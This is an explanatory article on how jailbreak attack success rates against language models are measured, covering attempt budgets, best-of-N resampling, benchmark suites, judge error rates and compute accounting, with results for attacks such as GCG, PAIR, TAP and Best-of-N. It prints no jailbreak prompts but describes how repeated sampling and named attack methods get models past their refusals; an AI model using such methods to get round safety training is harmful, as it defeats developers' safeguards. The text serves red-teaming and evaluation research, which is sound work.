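# Jailbreak success rates: how they are measured, and why they fall but do not reach zero

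## What a jailbreak success rate is and how one is computed

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like malware or weapons. Someone using a jailbreak pursues the same harmful goal but presents the request differently, and the model sometimes complies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test on which an attack succeeds, according to a human or automated judge. Researchers use it to rank attacks, and developers cite it when they compare models or announce that a new safeguard works.

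Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the original prompts to 18.65% for the reworked ones. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones. The drop might reflect real robustness, or those three models might simply have failed to interpret the reworked prompts.

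### Where a defence can sit

A developer can put a defence inside the model or around it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls these model-level and system-level defences.

Model-level defences mostly come from training. The developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards refusals, which builds refusal into the model's parameters. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in that training, so some developers train on jailbreaks too. The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for instance, pairs each harmful request with a jailbroken version of it and trains the model to answer both with the same refusal. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), this kind of training adds very little computation to each query, unlike many other defences.

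System-level defences do not change the model itself. The usual one is a classifier, a separate model or probe that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes two positions for a classifier. In front of the model, it reads only the prompt and can reject it before the main model runs. Behind the model, it reads both the prompt and the response, so it has more information and can catch what the first check missed. The output check can also fail, because a jailbroken model may help the user get around the filter. Mazeika and colleagues argue for using both kinds of defence for this reason. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that developers were adopting this layered approach by late 2025, with monitoring after release as a further layer.

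When a tester attacks a finished product, the "target model" in the success rate is the model together with any filters around it. A success rate measured on the model without those filters is for a different target.

### From a list of requests to one percentage

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

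JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where LLM(P) is the target model's response to P and JUDGE decides whether that response meets the goal. That gives one success. Getting from there to a percentage takes a set of requests, an attack, a target model with particular settings, a judge, and a rule that turns many attempts into one verdict per request. Change any of these and the percentage can move, even though nobody has built a better attack or a safer model.

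A request is one harmful goal, before anyone applies an attack to it. The choice of requests affects the success rate. Maple and colleagues tested about 12,000 prompts on twelve models and dropped any prompt that drew an unsafe response from fewer than two of them. Among the rest they favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Their 11.08% rate therefore applies to prompts that models usually refuse but sometimes don't, not to harmful prompts in general.

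Some requests used in jailbreak tests are barely harmful, so a model can be scored as unsafe for giving answers its developer would not object to. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 failed on 39% of its 160 forbidden questions with no attack applied. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the questions from an earlier version of that study and found that some only asked how adult content creators manage their online presence or how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten questions on political activities, the reviewers thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in the other two.

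The attack is the procedure that turns a request into the input the target model receives. Most attacks have settings, and the success rate varies a good deal with them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) therefore argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should report results over many configurations, not only the best one.

The target model's settings can also affect the success rate. One is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each response; at zero, the same input should return nearly the same output. Another is the standing instructions the developer gives the model. The permitted length of a response can matter too. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could shift the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for set phrases. Earlier papers had not controlled for this.

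The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Judges make errors and use different definitions of success. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, while others count only responses with information that would really help with the harmful goal.

The last link is the rule for combining attempts, and here the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It sounds like the share of attacks that worked. As Chouldechova and colleagues stress, it is normally the share of *goals* that the attacker met. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

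ASR = (number of requests with at least one successful attempt) / (number of requests)

Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and succeeds once on each of 40 requests and never on the other 60. The ASR is 40%, because a request counts as a success if any attempt on it works, even though only 4% of the attempts worked.

Not everyone follows this convention. HarmBench's formula divides successful test cases by all test cases, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. These methods all give the same rate when there is exactly one attempt per request, but the rates can differ greatly when there is more than one. Chouldechova and colleagues also found "Top-1" used for two different quantities. In one paper, a request counts as a success if any of the attacker's prompt templates works on it. Another paper reports the highest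 rate that any single template achieves over all the requests. If two templates each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### One attempt, many attempts and the attacker's budget

An attempt is one input sent to the target model and the model's response. The per-attempt rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the rate when the attacker gets one attempt per request.

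If attempts on a request are independent and each has the same chance p, the link between the two is short to derive. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen and colleagues work this through for p = 0.01, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 60% after 90, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance. If every request in a suite had this same p, the expected ASR@1 would be 1% and the expected ASR@90 would be about 60%. But real requests differ in difficulty, and averaging p across them before computing ASR@90 can give a very wrong answer.

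Independence can fail as well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a run of a hundred attempts per request in which the input never changed and the target model's temperature was zero. The responses differed only through small irregularities in how the computer batched its work, so the hundred attempts were much closer to one attempt copied out a hundred times. The paper recommends a quick check, which is to count the distinct responses and divide by N. It also gives a tidy way to estimate ASR@N from stored results. If a request has M stored attempts, of which k succeeded, then the chance that N of them drawn at random include a success is

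1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in 100 stored attempts, a draw of ten includes it 10% of the time. Averaging this over all the requests gives the estimate, and the researcher doesn't have to rerun anything for each new value of N.

When a conversation has several turns, researchers must choose what counts as one attempt. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), they usually treat the whole conversation as one attempt and judge only the final response. They can also count each turn as an attempt, which gives the attacker more chances in the same conversation.

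The "at least one" rule suits someone asking whether a determined attacker will eventually get an answer, since that attacker needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite rule, under which a request counts only if *all* the attempts succeed. This rule suits someone asking whether an attack is reliable. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is p^N, which falls as N grows. With ten attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds almost always under the first rule and about 35% of the time under the second.

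N is only one part of the attack budget, which covers all the attempts, computation, money or expert time the attacker may use. Budgets in published work differ enormously. An early version of the public leaderboard that Chao and colleagues run listed an average of 25 queries for an attack called Prompt with Random Search, 2,205 for PAIR and 12.8 million for GCG, all against Llama 2 behind the same filter. Papers also count in different units. Chu and colleagues found that a "step" meant a round of optimisation in GCG and a query to the target model in another attack, TAP, so they had to set their own definition before comparing them. Even attacks that get the same number of responses from the target can use different amounts of computation, since some run other models in the background or do heavy calculation before they send the target anything.

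### What the main public suites contain

Most published rates are measured using a few public collections of requests, which are all from 2023 and 2024 and still in use in 2026.

AdvBench came first. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. One part had 500 harmful strings, which the attacker had to get the model to reproduce exactly. The other had 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, and counted a "reasonable attempt" at complying as a success. This second part became widely used, though later researchers give its size as 520. It is also repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. Nguyen and colleagues still used AdvBench in October 2026, but only a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers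 had picked to avoid duplicates.

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine separate ways of running the test, and released HarmBench in February 2024 to standardise it. Its 510 behaviours consist of 200 plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. The first release included tests of 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for tuning and asked researchers not to tune on the other 410. The 2026 work on consistency training, described above, drew both its 100 training requests and its 100 test requests from HarmBench.

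StrongREJECT appeared the same month, with 313 requests in six categories. Souly and colleagues checked that current models refused every one of them, and chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that a grader could tell a good answer from an empty one. Its scoring is also different. Each response gets

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

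where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. The average of such scores is not a share of requests, and to get an ASR out of it somebody has to pick a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5. *Silent Alarm* (2026) used all 313 requests, along with the small grading model that Souly and colleagues had released.

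JailbreakBench followed in spring 2024 with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of them and took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. They also added 100 harmless requests on matching topics to detect false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request or a filter blocks it. These requests expose a defence that gets an ASR of zero by refusing everything. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes the JailbreakBench judge among six widely used judges, along with those of HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

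The suites share material, so good results on two of them are weaker evidence than they seem. A bigger concern is that the requests have been public for two years or more, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or not. That would lower the measured rate without making the model harder to jailbreak with requests it wasn't trained on. MLCommons keeps its benchmark's attack prompts secret partly for this reason.

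### How far chance can move a rate

Even with everything else fixed, a rate from a small suite is imprecise. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests. The ASR is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval, computed with Wilson's standard formula for proportions, runs from 11.2% to 33.0%. A method that draws intervals this way will capture the true rate about 95% of the time. If a rival attack succeeded on 15 of another 50 requests, it would score 30%, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Four times as many requests would roughly halve the width: 40 successes out of 200 gives 15.0% to 26.1%. (An attack that never succeeds still leaves room for a true rate above zero.)

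The calculation treats the requests as a random draw from some larger population, but the people who build suites pick requests by hand. It also takes the judge's verdicts as correct. Running more attacks on the same few requests is no substitute for adding requests. The MLCommons team had only 24 prompts per kind of harm, and its automatic judge made too many errors. Any margin of error it could have calculated would have covered only sampling variation, so it decided not to publish each model's results by type of harm until it can attach margins that also cover the judge's errors.

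## Comparing attacks that were given different numbers of attempts

In 2023 Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced the Generation Exploitation attack and compared it with GCG, one of the strongest attacks of the time. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized this comparison because the two attacks were given very different numbers of attempts.

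For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 optimisation steps on each request and then took one response from the model. For Generation Exploitation, they took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this picking step lowered the rate only modestly compared with letting the judge see every response, so the 89% is in effect the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

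That is a very easy test to pass. By the previous section's formula for independent attempts, a 1% chance per response gives a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

By the same formula, a chance of about 0.56% per response would be enough to produce an 89% success rate, if every request had that chance. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to take 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its run and measure how often at least one of them worked.

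### What two rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow from statistics the distinction between an estimand, which is the quantity someone wants to know, and an estimate, which is the number a particular test gives for it. Suppose that in a drug trial 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial. When the researchers claim that the new treatment is better for patients in general, they are using the percentages as estimates of survival in a larger population.

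The success rates for GCG and Generation Exploitation estimate different quantities. GCG's rate estimates the chance that one response succeeds on a harmful request drawn from some population of requests, while Generation Exploitation's estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses does. Confidence intervals don't fix this mismatch, since they only cover the error in estimating each quantity. Similarly, if a medical trial measured survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for an old one, a bigger trial would make both estimates more precise but still wouldn't show which treatment is better.

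They therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A rate can be invalid if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. To define an estimand, a researcher has to state what counts as success, which population the requests represent, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts.

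The number of attempts is only one way in which the quantities reported as attack success rates differ. Some researchers score an attack on the same requests they used to tune it, while others score it on new requests. Some use one attack for every request, and others build a new attack for each. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers may be unable to tell which quantity a percentage refers to.

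### Asking again as a baseline

Huang and colleagues might have reached 89% because some of the 49 settings make the model easier to jailbreak, or simply because they asked many times. To separate these explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 requests, but collected 49 responses for every combination of request and setting. They also added two settings with a higher temperature than any in the original.

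On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting and moved only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, or ASR@49, climbed as the temperature rose. It can do this while the single-response rate stands still, because an average hides how unevenly the chances fall across requests. Take two extreme cases:

- A model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. The single-response rate is 20%, and so is the best-of-49 rate.
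- A model complies 20% of the time with every request. The single-response rate is again 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 from something like the first case towards the second. The chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests had a small chance instead of practically none, and 49 tries are enough to turn a small chance into a likely success. The 7B model was a partial exception, because its single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature. For that model, the settings seem to have had some effect apart from the number of attempts.

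A new attack should have to outperform repeating the unaltered request, but most published baselines don't test this. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was a single response to the unaltered request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best attack, LAA, scored 88% (±4 points), and most of the others scored below 60%.

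The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. As the previous section described, many of the 160 requests are barely harmful, so any method can reach a high rate more easily. Still, a sophisticated attack that scores 60% with 50 tries doesn't look impressive next to a baseline that may reach 83% with no attack.

Resampling doesn't always do so well. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared unaltered requests with a modified version of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same judge and the same number of responses for both. With 50 responses to each of 100 HarmBench requests, the unaltered requests reached a success rate of 46% and the modified GCG reached 84%. Even 1,000 responses per request raised the rate for unaltered requests only to 65%. The optimisation clearly added something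 here that retrying could not, but showing this required a baseline with the same number of tries.

### Rankings that change with the number of tries

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when both were allowed the same maximum number of responses per request. They tested DeepInception and a rewriting attack on the open-weight model Vicuna with 50 requests. At first, DeepInception got one response per request, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for a maximum of 25 responses. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. This time DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

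With 50 requests, the 95% intervals for the two attacks don't overlap in either round, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance. Rewriting lost most of its responses and also four of its five starting points, which can change the prompts it reaches because every revision builds on earlier results. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Even in the second round, the attacks were not fully equal, because rewriting also uses the model to revise and check its prompts.

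*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard protocol for such comparisons, called Fair-ASR, which gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model. Each response counts as one call, even if it is a refusal or part of a warm-up, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten. Testing on a request stops at the first success. The result is a curve of ASR@N, where N is the number of calls to the target, rather than a single percentage.

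He and colleagues reran eleven attacks this way on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Three of the attacks were fixed sets of templates, and seven used a second language model, the attacker model, to write prompts. The last was Best-of-N (BoN), which needs no attacker model and relies on many attempts that each take little compute. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. On Llama 3.1 8B with HarmBench requests, the attack TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for BoN. After 100 calls, BoN had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

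The averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench show the same kind of crossing. These are success rates in percent for five of the attacks:

| Calls to the target | ReNeLLM | TAP | BoN | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
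| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

As the budget grows, PAIR moves from last of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked to third, then back down to sixth. It beats BoN at five calls but loses to it at almost every other budget in the table, so someone could support either conclusion by choosing which budget to report. ReNeLLM comes first at every budget, so not every ranking depends on that choice. He and colleagues also redrew the set of requests 2,000 times for two of the targets and found that the curves kept their general shape, although some attacks were too close to separate at particular budgets.

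Simple attacks did better than their reputation suggests. BoN averaged 81.3% on HarmBench after 100 calls, more than every attack with an attacker model except ReNeLLM. CodeAttack, which uses at most eight calls because it has only eight fixed templates, averaged 90.7%. Most attacks had much lower success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where He and colleagues allowed 20 calls and used a different judge. BoN averaged 7% across those three models, while ReNeLLM and TAP both averaged about 35%. TAP did better on GPT-5 and Claude, and ReNeLLM did much better on Gemini, so the ranking of attacks depends on the target model even with the same number of calls allowed. ReCode, an attack that He and colleagues built after seeing these results, averaged 70% within the same 20 calls.

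He and colleagues ran every target at temperature zero, where repeating a request achieves little. Their eleven attacks therefore don't include plain resampling of unaltered requests, the baseline that did so well on Llama 2, so the study doesn't show which attacks beat it.

### What a call leaves out

He and colleagues give three reasons for counting calls to the target model. Every attack on a closed model has to make them, anyone can count them, and they are scarce because providers limit usage and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

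Counting calls is still a rough measure because it leaves out the length of the prompts and responses, the provider's charges, and the hours someone spent writing the templates. CodeAttack needs few calls partly because researchers wrote its templates beforehand. The protocol also doesn't yet cover multi-turn conversations.

Counting calls to the target also leaves out whatever the attacker runs on other machines, so He and colleagues count calls to the attacker model separately. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed only one call to the target but an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker model. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and 7.1 to the attacker model. The better choice depends on whether the attacker is short of computing power or afraid of losing an account. Counting calls this way still treats all attacker models as alike. When He and colleagues swapped one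 small attacker model for another, AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

### Counting computation instead

Another approach is to add up all the arithmetic an attack requires, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) already did this, and included any helper models in the total. The usual estimate for running a language model is

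FLOPs ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Attacks like GCG also need backward passes, which work out how a change in the prompt would affect the output, and these cost about twice as much.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used this estimate to compare GCG, PAIR and an attack called JailBroken on ten models. They allowed up to ten rounds per request and plotted the success rate against the average computation used. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks reached 100% within ten rounds, so the usual table would show a tie. But to reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations per request, more than six times as many as JailBroken, which needed 9.2 trillion. PAIR needed 11.2 trillion. Wang, Balashankar and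 Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also compared four kinds of attack by FLOPs, and found that prompting-based attacks tended to use computation more efficiently than optimisation-based ones.

The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG is unfair whether it is measured in responses or computation, but which attack had the advantage depends on the measure. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 times as many responses as GCG. However, Beyer and colleagues found that one GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, and that the single response GCG samples at the end accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation. If the same ratio held in the 2023 test, GCG's 500 steps took about as much computation as 46,000 responses, which is more than 100 times what Generation Exploitation used, and GCG still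 scored lower.

The unit used to measure an attacker's effort can change which attack is best. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) considers attackers who can either try a new variant of a prompt or take another response to an old one. If effort is measured in responses, they should never reuse a variant. If it is measured in computation, another response to an old variant takes less than a response to a new one, because the computer has already processed the prompt, and the best plan in the paper's fitted example takes between one and nine responses per variant.

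He and colleagues object to FLOPs as the main budget. Nobody outside the company knows how much computation a closed model uses per response, so FLOPs can't be calculated for many of the models people most want to test. They also argue that the resources combined in the total are not interchangeable. Two attacks can use equal FLOPs while one sends the target a handful of prompts and the other sends hundreds, which a provider is far more likely to notice. Ehghaghi and colleagues would answer that FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, and that an attacker can convert them into energy, time or money. That answer works for someone attacking an open-weight model on their own machines, but less well for a customer of a commercial service, who pays by the token and may lose the account.

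FLOPs have other blind spots. A table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOPs attack, as the 2024 work on perplexity points out, although somebody had to find those jailbreaks. And larger models look safer on this scale than they are. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models. But the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it costs about 15 times as much anyway. Beyer and colleagues divide by the number of parameters when they compare models, which avoids this problem. (GCG's success rate after ten steps did fall, from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was also somewhat harder to jailbreak.)

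Budgets measured in money or hours of expert work would capture some of what calls and FLOPs miss. A later section describes an attempt to measure them.

### Best, mean and union over an attack's variants

Attempts can also enter a comparison before anyone reports a result, because researchers often try many combinations of an attack's settings and publish the best. Maple and colleagues, in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two more numbers beside that best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

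VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

where the mean is over all the variants tested. It is 0 if every variant does equally well and close to 1 if only one of many variants works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

They tested nine variants of PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. On the open-weight model Mistral-7B the best variant scored 69% and the mean was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425. At three rounds, at least one of the three templates worked on 88% of the requests. The gaps were larger for an attack called bijection learning, which they ran in 36 variants:

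| Target model | Best variant | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who read only that the attack scores 17% on Llama 3.1 8B would badly underestimate how many requests it can reach. Maple and colleagues stress that they want these numbers published alongside the best rate. Most researchers have already run the variants to choose one, so the extra work is small.

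Both measures have weaknesses, however. VSM depends heavily on which variants researchers include, so their choice can make an attack look consistent or erratic. In the Mistral-7B results, 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Keeping only the six that share the most effective value of one setting raises the mean to 65.7% and lowers VSM from 0.80 to 0.19.

Union Coverage has the same problem as the 89% for Generation Exploitation. A union over 36 variants gives the attacker 36 tries per request, while the best variant had one. Maple and colleagues read the gap between the two as a sign that different variants succeed on different requests, but some of it might come from repeated attempts. They didn't test this by running the best variant 36 times on each request.

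### The case for keeping best-of-N figures

The 89% rate for Generation Exploitation still means that an attacker who collects 392 responses to each request can expect to succeed on most requests. A simple script can collect that many, and the attacker doesn't have to read them all, since a scoring model can pick out the promising ones, as it did in the original experiment. The mistake was comparing this rate with a single-response rate for GCG, not reporting the rate itself.

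Developers also need to know how often attacks succeed over repeated tries. Beyer and colleagues point out that a widely used model answers so many people that even rare failures will happen. In their tests, with one response per request, a GCG attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and on 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. A test that stopped at one response would therefore wrongly rank Gemma as safer against persistent attackers.

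Defaulting to a large N is the opposite mistake. Not every attacker can make hundreds of attempts before the provider steps in, and with enough attempts, success rates against many quite different models will approach 100%. A judge that occasionally accepts a useless response also inflates the success rate more as N grows, because one such error is enough to count a request as a success. Nguyen et al. and He et al. therefore both recommend publishing success rates for a range of attempt budgets, so that readers can pick the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.

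Researchers can recalculate published success rates only if there is a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2 because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

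## Eight attacks scored by three judges

Even with a full record of every attempt, someone has to decide which responses count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this decision matters. Their comparison of DeepInception with a rewriting attack, described in the previous section, was a follow-up to a larger benchmark of eight attacks on three small open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests on every model, so each attack had 150 combinations of request and model to succeed on. They scored the results with three judges:

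- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list.
- The classifier is a small model that Huang and colleagues trained for their work on Generation Exploitation. It gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
- The Qwen3 judge is a general-purpose model, Qwen3 30B, following StrongREJECT's written scoring instructions with the same cut-off.

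These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

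Two of the three judges rank the low-resource-language attack, which relies on translation, best of the eight, and the third ranks it worst. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

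The Qwen3 judge was not the strictest on every attack. The classifier gave DeepInception zero successes on all three models, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 37.3%. For the in-context attack, the Qwen3 judge counted slightly more successes than keyword matching did, presumably because a model can use a refusal phrase and then answer anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues can't say which judge is right because they had no human labels. It is also not fully clear which responses each judge evaluated. When an attack produced several responses to a request, keyword matching counted the request as a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase. A separate scoring model picked one response for the classifier, while the Qwen3 judge scored them all and kept the highest score. These differences in selection could explain some of the gaps in the table, but probably not the two most striking ones. DeepInception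 produced only one response per request, which left nothing to select. For the translation attack, the Qwen3 judge kept the highest of four scores per request, yet still found only four successes in 150.

PAP's first place under the Qwen3 judge is less certain because Qwen3 30B also wrote the prompts for that attack, so the score isn't independent of the attack. Results from three small models and 50 requests also may not carry over to commercial systems.

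### The same requests asked 100 times

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times with no attack applied. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. In the main benchmark, where Llama 2 gave one response to each unaltered request, none of the judges found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge.

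The 100% means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read responses and estimated a success rate of about 42%, but this was an informal check with no written criteria. The estimate suggests that Llama 2 gives harmful help on many requests if someone asks often enough. It is hard to say how many, because judges make errors, and they are more likely to make at least one when scoring 100 responses than when scoring a single response.

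### How a judge's errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed responses that it also counts as successes. Suppose each request gets one response and the true success rate is *a*. The judge correctly counts a share TPR of the successes, and wrongly counts a share FPR of the remaining 1 − a. So, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it,

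expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

False positives matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a defence lowers the true rate to 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected measured rate is then 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and most of it comes from false positives. When the true rate is high, missed successes matter more.

A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks succeed on both systems 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

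| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so publishing only that figure would hide the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite published results where the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge scored one attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

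If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The error rates are hard to know because they have to come from human labels on the same kind of responses. A researcher comparing two models or two attacks therefore needs labels for both. The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference. It can give a negative answer if the measured rate falls below the estimated FPR.

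### False positives over many attempts

The formula for the expected ASR covers one response per request. With more responses, false positives add up in the same way as real successes. For a model that never gives harmful help, the chance of at least one false positive in N independent verdicts is

1 − (1 − FPR)^N

If the judge has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that it wrongly counts at least one attempt as a success is about 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. A perfectly safe model would therefore have a measured success rate of about 63% after 100 attempts.

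Real errors are probably less evenly spread. A judge may never misread a plain refusal but often misread one odd kind of response, so its false positives would cluster on the requests that produce it, and the total would grow more slowly than the formula predicts. But a judge checked only on single responses still isn't safe to use for ASR@100.

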